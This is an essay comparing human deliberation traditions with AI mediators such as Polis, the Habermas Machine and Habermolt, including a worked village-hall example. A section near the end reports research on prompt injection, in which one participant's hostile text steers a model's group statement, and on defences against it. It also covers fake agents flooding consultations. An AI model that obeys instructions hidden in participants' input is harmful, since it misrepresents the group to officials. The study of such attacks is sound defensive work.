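Organisers also have considerable influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and in about half of the conversations, participants' statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. Polis does not tell participants whether the moderator accepted their statements.

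### Uber in Taiwan

Polis became well known through vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteer programmers helped set up after students occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. In 2015 the organisers used vTaiwan to consult the public on how the government should regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women from different regions.

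Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Polis divided the participants into supporters and opponents of Uber. According to Small and colleagues, both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. They also agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve ordinary taxis.

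Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A pollster with a fixed list of questions might have asked only about manners and missed this agreement. Because participants could write their own statements, they had a better chance of finding wording that both sides could accept.

After the vote, the organisers took its results to a face-to-face meeting with the people affected, and officials then wrote the rules. In 2016 Taiwan created a class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that did not have to be yellow. Uber stayed outside the scheme at first. It suspended its service in February 2017 after the government sharply raised fines for unlicensed transport, and returned two months later using licensed car-rental companies. The outcome broadly fits what participants had agreed on. But the transport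 ministry already had reasons to regulate Uber, so the consultation probably influenced the content of the new rules more than the decision to make them.

Some later rounds drew fewer people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes one in December 2024 in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei. The workshop participants chose to attend, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

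### Is a shared voting pattern a consensus?

A civic association in a small Dutch city tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told the anthropologist Janet Connor that the software had identified a consensus among statements that were unrelated in substance. He thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person, and he also worried about giving data to an American company.

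In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) uses his complaint to examine the idea of consensus behind the software. She studied the founders' talks, interviews and papers, along with data from past conversations. She argues that the founders treat consensus as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that a computer can reveal. On this view, political conflict is interference that hides the pattern. De la Rive Box holds that a group has no consensus until its members create one by talking.

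Polis does not find consensus as defined here, because participants neither discuss the question nor make a decision. They also never vote on the winning statements as a package. Nearly everyone in a town might agree that it should repair the roads and that it should not raise taxes, without considering whether it can do both. This is less of a problem when people meet to discuss the results, as they did in vTaiwan, than when the organiser only publishes the winning statements.

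Connor is more worried about adding language models. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Polis's developers and Anthropic tested Claude on a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude summarised the residents' statements, then used the summary to write new ones likely to win wide agreement. One said that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' most popular statements were much more specific. Residents wanted cheaper internet service and better traffic flow on Scottsville Road, and 509 of the 532 who took a side agreed that officials with a connection to a project should not vote on it.

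Claude's six statements left out the complaints about developers and conflicts of interest. They also tended to say what "we" should do, whereas residents more often made demands of local government, so a council could endorse all six without changing anything.

Other language models might not write so blandly. Claude was working from a summary that omitted the street names and the companies, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. The developers could not test the statements on residents, so nobody knows whether residents would have accepted them. Still, as with the Habermas Machine, aiming only for wide agreement favors vague statements.

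### Language models in real consultations

Bowling Green held a much larger consultation in early 2025, when Warren County, which includes the city, asked residents what they wanted from the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people used Polis, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. Volunteers screened the statements, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort them into topics and summarise the results. The county planned to use the findings in its long-term plan. Residents had written the statements and voted on them, so a reader could check the models' summary against the votes.

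A consultation that collects long written answers is harder to check. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government, to group answers from more than 2,000 people about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials also went through the answers themselves, and the UK government reported that the two sets of results were almost identical. The Scottish government introduced a bill on these procedures that October. The close match on the main themes is reassuring, but if two people out of 2,000 noticed a serious flaw in the plan, the tool could miss it and still match the officials almost perfectly.

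Citizens' assemblies use language models for similar jobs on a smaller scale. In Esch-sur-Alzette, a city in Luxembourg, 40 assembly members deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, a Dutch company's tool called Dembrane produced a summary for each member in their own language, which facilitators reviewed first. Chwalisz and colleagues describe the summaries as a starting point for members to revise. The members' revisions are important because few facilitators can read seven languages, but each member can tell whether the summary has misrepresented what they said. Chwalisz and colleagues do not report how many errors the facilitators found or what the city did with the assembly's conclusions.

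Assemblies in Japan have used an AI tool called Cartographer before members talk. After an expert has spoken, each member answers the tool's questions about what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members at each table then look at the answers together on a screen. This lets quieter people contribute before anyone has dominated the conversation. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the tool's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the language of the summaries can still shape what people think, and that people may mistake the system's polished wording for their own view.

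### Could the tools make people worse at deliberating?

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that an assembly should do more than produce recommendations. In its July 2026 paper, Chwalisz and colleagues say that assemblies also develop seven "deliberative muscles", which weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

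The paper uses a test from the scientist David Krakauer, in which a tool is complementary if people keep the ability after the tool is gone and competitive if the ability fades. For example, people who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one.

Chwalisz and colleagues think participants lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, translation and scheduling, because doing these tasks doesn't make people better citizens. An AI-drafted summary does some of the members' work for them, which may be worthwhile if they then question and revise it. But Chwalisz and colleagues think that letting AI interpret or run a discussion defeats the purpose of having one. One facilitator called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others noticed that the room lost energy when AI took over this work.

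The evidence for lasting harm is thin. The paper cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people who used AI for about ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. That is some reason for concern, but doing worse at these tasks is different from becoming worse at listening to other people. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few deliberation tools have gone through the test, so they mostly reason about likely effects. They also admit that a competitive tool can open up new skills, as a calculator does for more advanced mathematics. One of them co-founded Dembrane, so the paper's favourable view of Dembrane's summaries is not independent.

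Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, offer a little evidence that AI can help people practise building support for a policy. They built a tool from voice interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring foreign workers. A user writes a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The user can then revise it to win more support.

In a randomised experiment, 44 students saw the predicted support, and half of them could also listen to interviewees explain their views. Students who could hear the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. This suggests that hearing why people object is more useful than knowing how many do. However, the experiment did not check whether these students deliberated better afterwards without the tool, as Krakauer's test requires.

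Revel's trial comes closer to passing it. People who had talked through their views with a chatbot then had better discussions with one another, though nobody knows whether the benefit lasted beyond those discussions. An assembly could run a similar test over several weekends by giving only some tables an AI tool, then taking it away for the last weekend and comparing those tables' discussions with the others'.

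Other researchers deliberately make AI less convenient. Ohren and colleagues describe four EU-funded workshops in 2024, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, that used "meaningful frictions" to slow people down and make them question the system. They also cite Nardine Alnemr's warning that software that corrects grammar can discourage storytelling and non-standard language. Putting every contribution into the same formal style may save time, but it could also remove what made some of them persuasive.

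### Who stays away when AI runs the meeting?

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports the survey mentioned earlier, in which Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. In February 2025 the researchers questioned 1,850 people chosen to match the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in organising a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the deliberation.

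Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower, or about 0.22 standard deviations. People were especially hesitant about letting AI summarise and organise arguments, the tasks organisers most often want it for. They were about as comfortable with an AI fact-checker as with a human one.

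The average conceals a divide. For people with average views on everything else, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's estimates imply the following:

| Concern about AI's risks | Loss of interest when AI does the task |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.13 points |
| Average | 0.30 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.47 points |

People who saw more benefits in AI, used it more often or thought it could have human qualities were less put off by it. Those with the most favourable attitudes showed little or no loss of interest. General attitudes to technology made no significant difference, so the reluctance seems specific to AI.

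Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", and say it does not follow the familiar divisions by education or social background. If they are right, an assembly could match the population on age, sex and schooling and still have too few members who distrust AI. That would be most damaging for an assembly on AI policy. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when recruiting and set quotas based on the answers, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change.

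People who say they are interested may not give up a weekend to take part. But most people who receive an invitation, like the survey's respondents, will not have tried an AI facilitator, so the survey is a reasonable guide to their first reaction. Attitudes may have shifted since early 2025, and people in other countries may react differently.

### Sending an AI agent instead

Users of Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate on their behalf, don't have to attend discussions themselves. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information to represent the user. When Low and colleagues published their report in May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions. That is an average of about 15 opinions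 per agent, and few people would take part in that many consultations themselves.

A discussion has no fixed end. When an agent adds a new group statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it up or down later. Low and colleagues call this "lazy consensus" because the result stands for everyone, though they need not be present at the same time. A Quaker clerk would probably ask whether the absent members knew that the result had changed.

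Low and colleagues tested how well the agents represented different people by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, which suggests that the similarity was not specific to one model. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

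The comparison is limited because it included 766 opinions written from memory but only 33 written after an interview, and people who sit through an interview may have stronger views to begin with. Varied opinions can also misrepresent the users they are written for. A better test would show users what their agents wrote and ask whether they agreed, ideally before the site counted those opinions.

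Habermolt lets users correct their agents, but few do. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future. Its earlier opinions stay in other discussions until the user finds and edits each one, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct. The site also cannot distinguish users who are correcting a misrepresentation from those who have changed their minds.

A user who stays away misses the chance to change their mind by listening to other people. Chwalisz and colleagues similarly object that simulated publics leave no citizen more capable than before. In Kahnawà:ke in 2013, people who came to a meeting on behalf of relatives could tell them afterwards what the neighbours had said. A Habermolt user can read the winning statement and may learn from it, but Low and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether taking part through an agent changes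 anyone's views.

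## One disagreement taken through each procedure

No one has taken the same dispute to a Quaker clerk, a sociocratic facilitator and the Habermas Machine, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the procedure or the people. An invented case can keep the people the same. Suppose twelve people run a village hall and must decide whether to allow Saturday night parties. Option A allows them until midnight, B bans them, and C allows them until nine.

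Seven members want A, because the hall cannot pay its heating bill without the income. The other five want B. Two of them run a Sunday lunch club for pensioners in the hall, and say that nobody would have time to clean up after a midnight finish. Their objection to A is a reasoned one, because the hall exists to serve the village's clubs. The remaining three dislike the noise but could put up with it.

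| | Seven members | Three members | Two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of preference | A, C, B | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Could live with A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could live with B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could live with C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Voting on the party

If everyone votes for a favourite, A gets seven votes, B gets five and C gets none. If they vote on two options at a time, C beats B by seven to five but loses to A by the same margin, so A still wins. The Habermas Machine's counting rule would therefore also pick A, assuming the system had written one draft for each option.

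A higher threshold does not necessarily protect the two. newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs citizens' juries, recommends requiring 80% support for a final decision (*What is a Citizens' Jury?*). Its *UNDEF Handbook* (2018) says the facilitator should ask at the end of a jury, "can I live with this recommendation?" Ten of the twelve (83%) could live with A, so A passes. All twelve could live with C, so it would pass too, but a facilitator who tests A first may never test C.

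Members can also gain by exaggerating under this test. The three prefer C to A, so one of them could claim to find A intolerable, which would cut A's support to 75% and defeat it. The seven could respond by claiming that they cannot live with C. If the lunch club's organisers lose, they could put their view in a minority report. Under the handbook, this requires at least 10% of members, so one objector among twelve would be too few.

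### Consent, unity and the two benches

In a sociocratic circle, the two would block A by objecting that it harms the hall's purpose. The seven could block B by objecting that a hall without heating is no use to the clubs either. Nobody objects to C, so it passes.

But consent could also lead to a version of A. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* suggests changing the proposal, reviewing it sooner, or going ahead while measuring whether the feared harm occurs. The circle might try midnight parties for two months and stop if the lunch club finds the hall dirty more than once. This would give the seven what they wanted for now, at the pensioners' risk.

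A Quaker clerk might hear the meeting moving towards C and draft a minute for C, or might postpone the item. If the two say they will not stand in the way of A, the clerk might instead minute A and record them as standing aside. Bernard, in *The Quaker-Decision Process and The Art of Clerking*, says that each meeting can interpret terms such as "unity" and "standing aside" slightly differently, so the same twelve people might get different results in different meetings. *Consenting, Objecting and Stepping-Aside*, a post on a sociocracy forum, gives a practical reason for not allowing members to stand aside, which is that those who do so take no responsibility for the decision and can later say "I told you so".

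Twelve villagers cannot stand in for the Haudenosaunee Grand Council, whose chiefs answer to clans and clan mothers. The council's written rules do show how much an objector's seat can matter. Suppose two chiefs object to a proposal like A that everyone else would accept. *The Great Binding Law, Gayanashagowa*, an online copy of the version that Arthur Parker published, gives different results for different seats:

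- **Mohawk:** The two can stop A before it even reaches the Senecas.
- **Oneida or Cayuga:** The two can keep their side from agreeing to A. If it replies with C and the other side insists on A, the firekeepers choose.
- **Onondaga:** Each firekeeper must agree with the majority of firekeepers "without unwarrantable dissent". Even if the two persuade the rest, the other nations can overrule them by agreeing on A again.

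An objection is therefore strongest at the beginning and weakest at the end, at least in this version. The firekeepers may also be a party to the dispute. Two Row Times reports that the Onondaga and Cayuga chiefs at Six Nations disagreed with the Elder Brothers over a tobacco law, and calls the dispute "a true stalemate".

### A count that picks C

An AI mediator could count votes differently from the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues call the counting rule a "transparent lever" that designers could adjust, for example to give minorities more influence. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the present rule overrides minorities too readily. They propose choosing from the "proportional veto core", an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

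Under this rule, a group with a share t of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − t of the options to it. The five who want B are 42% of the voters, so to block A they must prefer more than 58% of the options to it. They prefer both B and C, which is 67%, so they can block A. The seven can block B in the same way. Neither group can block C, because each prefers only one option to it, or 33%, so C is the only option left.

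Consent also leads to C, but under consent two people block A by explaining what is wrong with it. This rule excludes A only because five people oppose it, regardless of whether they could live with it, as three of them could. If only four had opposed A, the rule would have allowed both A and C.

Chooi and colleagues tested their idea on opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups would have blocked under their rule. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, but much worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. These tests don't show whether real people would be happier with the results.

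### If nobody thinks of C

Suppose the twelve consider only A and B:

| Procedure | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A |
| 80% could live with it | A or C | A |
| Consent | C | No change |
| Everyone must accept | C | No change |
| Quaker meeting | C, delay, or A with two standing aside | Delay, or A with two standing aside |
| Grand Council's written rules | Depends on where the two sit | Depends on where the two sit |
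| Habermas Machine's count | A | A |
| Proportional veto core | C | A |

The proportional veto core switches to A because the five now prefer only B to A. B is 50% of the options, and they need 58% to veto A.

Under consent or unanimity, the result depends on what the hall does now. If it has never held parties, no change means B, which the five want and the seven find unacceptable. If it has held midnight parties for years, no change means A, which the lunch club has to put up with. Under Sociocracy 3.0, the seven could object to B as an existing policy, but the circle would still need another idea.

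*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* sets out the familiar objection that such rules favour the present arrangement and the people who like it. If the hall does not host parties now, all twelve members must agree before it can, so any one of them can block the change.

Some groups accept this openly. Kahentinetha, a Mohawk writer from Kahnawà:ke, explains in a letter to Canada's prime minister, *Art of Consensual Decision Making* (2026), that "if there is no consensus, the consensus is to retain the status quo". She also says that her people's process always achieves 100% agreement. That is easier if leaving things alone counts as agreement, though the process also requires everyone to understand the others' views and to review decisions regularly.

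In the community project yunity, members rate how strongly they resist each proposal, and the ballot always includes two extra options, keeping everything as it is and looking for other solutions. At the village hall, the seven could record how much they resist having no parties, instead of getting that result by default. The group could also vote to keep looking for something like C.

Even so, somebody may have to accept a decision they would have refused. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that people are unavoidably vulnerable to the authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is impossible. If A and B are the only options, the members can choose to impose on either the lunch club or the people who need the income, but a right to refuse cannot protect both groups.

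### Finding an option and closing on it

The group can reach C only if somebody suggests it and the closing rule allows it to win. If a mediator suggests C, the group will still pick A under majority rule, but it can choose C under consent. The Habermas Machine both generates proposals and selects among them, so a good result does not by itself show which step was responsible.

Theories of voting have mostly dealt with closing a decision. *Generative Social Choice* points out that they traditionally apply to a few predetermined options, whereas language models can write new ones. In a trial of the paper's method, 84 of 100 Americans felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a set of five statements about abortion. But the statements could contradict each other, so people can feel well represented even if nobody has found a compromise.

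*United for Change* (2020) treats discussion as a search. Members propose alternatives and can join a coalition behind a proposal they prefer to the present arrangement. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), Briman and Shapiro describe finding proposals that unite people as an open question. They use language models to measure how far apart texts are in meaning and to suggest compromises, and they tested this on simulated coalitions.

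At the village hall, looking for a compromise between parties until midnight and no parties would quickly lead to a nine o'clock finish. It could easily miss option D, which is to allow parties until midnight and use some of the rent to pay for a cleaner early on Sunday. D might suit the seven better than C, and it would remove the other two's objection. The rankings contain no information about cleaning, so somebody has to ask the two what is wrong with A.

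Quaker and sociocratic practice both allow for such a discovery. Quakers in Britain say that a meeting may find "a new way" that nobody present had seen alone. They also tell clerks who have drafted alternative minutes to be ready for the meeting to decide something else. After an objection, Sociocracy For All recommends asking each member in turn for ideas, so the objector doesn't have to solve the problem alone. At a Kahnawà:ke hearing, the two would have a duty to suggest an alternative or help find one.

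Somebody still has to turn the ideas into a proposal. When a reader asked Sociocracy For All what to do if six people suggest six different wordings, it answered that the facilitator makes sure there is a proposal, by writing it or asking a particular person to. An AI mediator that writes all the drafts has this power over the wording every time.

Whoever writes the drafts can decide the vote even if somebody else counts it. Suppose a language model writes ten statements, of which six are versions of A, two of B and two of C. Under the proportional veto core, the five now prefer only 40% of the statements to A, so they cannot block it. The seven prefer 60% of them to C, more than the 42% they need, so they can block C. Only versions of A remain, even though the same rule protected the five before.

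Exact copies do not affect the Schulze method in this way, but Chooi and colleagues think the mix of drafts should matter. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method lets a slight majority choose the insult, while their rule lets a small minority block it. They accept that their rule works only if voters find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, so anyone trying to capture the procedure has a reason to control that source.

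### The procedures side by side

| Step | Quaker meeting | Grand Council | Sociocratic circle | Citizens' assembly | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Members who attend | Chiefs chosen through their clans | Members of the circle | People chosen by lottery | Small groups |
| Who sets the agenda? | Clerk | Firekeepers judge whether a matter needs a council | Members bring proposals | Usually the sponsor | Organiser |
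| How do people speak? | To the whole meeting, with pauses | Within nations, then across the fire | In rounds | At small tables | In writing, to the system |
| Who states the group's view? | Clerk | Speakers for each side | Proposer or facilitator | Members, often with staff | Language model |
| How does it close? | Meeting accepts a minute | Sides agree and firekeepers confirm | No reasoned objection | Usually a vote | Ranked count |
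| What happens to dissent? | Members stand aside, sometimes on the record | The matter goes back across the fire | The circle changes the proposal | Vote totals or a minority report | Critiques inform a revision |
| Who carries it out? | The meeting | The nations | The circle | Usually a government | Nobody, in the experiments |

An organiser could copy most of the entries in this table, but not the circumstances that make them work. Quakers believe there is a right way forward to find, which gives the seven a reason to keep listening after they have enough votes. Kahentinetha's process gives people a common test, since every decision must preserve peace, be morally right and protect the nation for generations to come. A sociocratic circle shares only its aim, and the twelve might disagree about whether the hall exists mainly for its clubs or for the whole village.

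A larger group is more likely to include someone who objects. Suppose each member independently has a one in twenty chance of seriously objecting to a proposal. A group of twelve would have no objections 54% of the time, a council of fifty 8% of the time, and an assembly of 150 about once in 2,200 proposals. The Grand Council addresses this by having each nation's chiefs agree among themselves first. An 80% rule lets the assembly of 150 overrule up to thirty people.

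Language models can help large groups develop proposals, even when the groups decide by vote. At a Taiwanese online assembly, language models combined ideas from 45 small discussion rooms, and experts answered questions about whether the proposals were feasible. More than 85% of participants then supported the proposals, and the organisers reported that the rest could live with them.

If the twelve meet every month, the seven have a reason not to humiliate the two, whose help they may need when the roof leaks. The group can also correct a mistake at a later meeting. Quakers in Britain describe members who gave way to the meeting and whose view the Society later accepted. People who meet only once cannot promise each other a future favour or review, so they have more reason to insist on protection now.

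Members who can leave have another kind of power. If the lunch club's rent pays for most of the hall's upkeep, the two can threaten to move it elsewhere under any voting rule. In 2016 local meetings were leaving a Quaker yearly meeting in North Carolina and taking their financial contributions with them, while others threatened to follow unless it reached unity on theology. Someone who finds the hall's parties unbearable but cannot afford to move house lacks this power.

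Time limits what any group can find. newDemocracy thinks a jury needs at least 40 hours together, or 480 hours in total for twelve people. A Habermas Machine round takes each person about fifteen minutes, or three hours in total. The longer process could uncover the cleaning problem and test several solutions, but few villages would spend 480 hours settling party times. Meeting in person doesn't guarantee a result either. The Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke's *Justice Hearing Results* (2009) reports that about forty people seemed close to consensus when their three-hour limit ran out, so they reached no formal conclusion.

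newDemocracy's handbook sets a different kind of deadline, a clear last call for ideas, after which members cannot go back to generating new ones. This helps a jury finish its report, but someone who thinks of the cleaner a day later may be too late.

The decision also affects the hall's neighbours and the pensioners who come to lunch, but none of them is among the twelve. All twelve might accept C while the family next door has to listen to music every Saturday until nine. A closing rule can protect only the people who take part, so the hall's members would have to decide whether to include the family before choosing between consent and an 80% threshold.

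## Who can capture the outcome, in the traditions and in AI mediators

Capture is control of a decision procedure by a person, faction, sponsor or outside power for its own ends. One way to capture a procedure is to bring in people who should have no say, as factions in Kahnawà:ke used to do by stacking band meetings with supporters. Those factions had to bring real people into a room, but an organiser who collects written opinions online may not be able to tell whether ten contributors are ten people or one.

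### Fake and simulated participants

Suppose the twelve hall members decide online and use the proportional veto core, which lets a large enough group block an option. The five who oppose midnight parties can block them, so the nine o'clock finish wins. If someone registers three fake members who want midnight parties, the five become exactly a third of the voters and lose their veto. A fourth fake member lets the midnight side block the nine o'clock finish too, which leaves midnight parties as the only option. Under consent, no number of fake members could force the parties through, but a single one could delay the group's decisions by inventing plausible objections.

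*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook does not make decisions for anyone, but a consultation that gave each agent there a vote would have given the average owner nearly ninety.

Citizens' assemblies are much harder to flood, because organisers start from a list of real people and choose whom to invite. An online consultation could check identities against a similar list, then remove the names before the AI mediator reads anything, so people can still write frankly.

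Organisers who fill empty seats with AI agents that imitate absent people may overstate how much the group agrees. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups reached full agreement too often and left too little room for minority positions. That error would help a sponsor who wants to claim public support.

Real people can also submit opinions that are not quite their own. United States federal agencies publish draft rules, and anyone may comment on them. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million such comments, shows that agencies that rewrite a provision adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time. In the paper's tests, language models asked how draft rules should change mostly made claims that government bodies and companies had made, and rarely those of labour unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a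 model to write as a particular kind of person did not help. A union member who asks a chatbot for a comment without explaining what she wants could end up submitting her employer's argument.

### The operator's settings

Sponsors of citizens' assemblies usually choose the question, and a Quaker clerk can keep a subject off the agenda. Whoever operates an AI mediator can do both, and also chooses the model, its instructions and the counting rule. Participants can read the question and complain if it is slanted, but they usually cannot see the other settings.

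A single instruction can greatly change what an AI mediator writes. When Low and colleagues asked one model to write group statements with its standard instructions, two AI judges rated the results 1.8 and 1.4 out of 5 for usefulness to a policymaker. Telling the same model to be specific raised the ratings to 3.9 and 2.9. A council that wanted a consultation to produce nothing inconvenient could therefore ask for common ground in general terms, without giving a dishonest instruction.

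The operator also chooses the counting rule. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine uses a voting rule to select a statement, although nobody has clearly defined what it would mean for that rule to find common ground. An operator can therefore defend several rules, and at the village hall the choice between them decides whether parties end at nine or midnight.

An operator can also run the system repeatedly and keep the result it likes, because language models rarely produce the same text twice. If each run has a 20% chance of producing a statement that suits the sponsor, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one. Publishing the settings and the number of runs before anyone submits an opinion would prevent this. It would also stop the operator from choosing a counting rule after seeing who is likely to win.

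The company that supplies the model may have its own interests. Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that a socially useful tool makes AI look less risky and so weakens demands to regulate it. This suggests a possible motive, but isn't evidence that Google's interests affected any group statement. Such a motive would still be a good reason not to let an AI company's product mediate an assembly on AI regulation. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, leave open who should be responsible for training and deploying an AI mediator.

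### Members who exaggerate

In a sociocratic circle, people who can describe a private need as harm to the organisation have an advantage. With an AI mediator, people may gain by exaggerating their views. How much they gain depends partly on the counting rule.

Suppose five hall members propose £20, £30, £40, £50 and £60 a month for cleaning. The average and the median (the middle figure) are both £40. If the member who wants £60 asks for £160 instead, the average rises to the £60 she wanted, but the median stays at £40. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that nobody can use a false figure to pull a median towards their own view.

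This protection breaks down when a group has to answer several connected questions. Here three members estimate how many parties the hall will host, what rent it can charge and how much it will earn:

| | Parties a year | Rent per party | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | £100 | £1,000 |
| Member 2 | 20 | £40 | £800 |
| Member 3 | 12 | £90 | £1,080 |
| Median | 12 | £90 | £1,000 |

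Each member's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, because twelve parties at £90 would bring in £1,080. The members could fix this by calculating income from the other two medians. But Member 1, who expects £1,000, can then bring the forecast closer to that by giving the rent as £85 instead of £100, which lowers the median rent to £85 and the forecast to £1,020.

Dietrich and List show that this problem is general. When three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can simultaneously accept every consistent set of judgements, always give a consistent answer, treat members equally, treat competing views evenly and prevent members from gaining by misreporting. They compare this to an older theorem about elections, which implies that rankings like those the Habermas Machine uses can be manipulated too. Veto rules may be no safer. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026)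 analyses several of them but assumes that voters are truthful and leaves open whether the rules resist misreporting.

Dietrich and List note that whether people exploit an opportunity to manipulate depends on how much they know about the others' judgements and whether they care about being truthful. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote their opinions before seeing anyone else's, so they had little information to help them manipulate the outcome. Tessler and colleagues worry more about people who use such a system repeatedly and learn how it reacts.

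### Input aimed at the software

A participant can also write text meant to influence the AI model directly instead of persuading the other members. The model receives the operator's instructions and the participants' opinions together as text, and may treat an opinion as an instruction. A human clerk given such a note would probably read it out to the meeting.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, measured how often one hostile participant could change a group's statement. He took opinions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, replaced one person's opinion in each group with a hostile text, and had seven fairly small models write group statements. Texts promoting a policy turned neutral statements into support 79% of the time and opposing statements into support 58% of the time. Texts against a policy succeeded less often, but they also worked better on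 neutral statements. Evenly divided groups were therefore the most vulnerable, and they are also the groups most likely to want a mediator.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, one at a time:

| Defences in use | Statements that failed to keep the group's position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspicious contributions | 47.7% |
| The filter, plus short notes in place of people's own words | 41.6% |
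| Both, plus training to count each side before writing | 20.2% |

The filter caught over 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, but it lowered the failure rate by only ten percentage points. Many of the remaining failures seem to have occurred because the model was bad at identifying the majority view, and training it to count first helped most.

These defences have drawbacks. When nobody was attacking, the protected model's position differed from the unprotected model's in about 15% of cases. Short notes lose the personal wording that can make an opinion persuasive. And a model trained to follow the majority may resist one hostile participant while giving an honest minority no more influence than a vote would.

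The test also left out the Habermas Machine's safeguard, in which participants rank several statements and criticise the winner. Five people would probably notice a statement that reversed what most of them had written, but an official reading a summary of 2,000 comments probably would not.

### Whose views a summary drops

Before the Quaker separation of 1827, a clerk in Philadelphia called on city businessmen far more often than on farmers. An AI summariser can similarly favour some speakers without anyone intending it.

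Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They had another model try to reconstruct each speaker's position from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models favoured late speakers and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias.

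The summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what other parties said. They represented speakers of languages other than English less well, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the meaning may have been lost in translation. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the speaking-order bias. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries reduced that bias, but differences between parties and languages remained.

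People with unusual views face a similar disadvantage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on written opinions from Americans. On each of two questions, 1,000 people said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every model represented those who said yes less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for the question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for the one about how AI changes people's lives. The 0.08 gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models.

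The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not their writers thought so. The models represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with a difference of no more than 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, so a summariser could miss two different groups of people. People who felt alone in their view often expressed common opinions hesitantly, while people with rare arguments often did not realise that they were rare.

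Neither study compared the models with human note-takers, who also forget the middle of a long debate. A program scored the 18-model test, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. But both studies found omissions that no one could detect from reading a single summary, and telling the models to be fair made little difference where the researchers tried it.

### Feeling heard without having influence

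Capture can also happen after a group has finished deliberating. Canada could disregard the Haudenosaunee chiefs in 1924 because it decided which council to recognise, and French ministers rewrote proposals from the citizens' climate convention. An AI mediator cannot make a government act on what participants say, but it may make participants feel better about the process.

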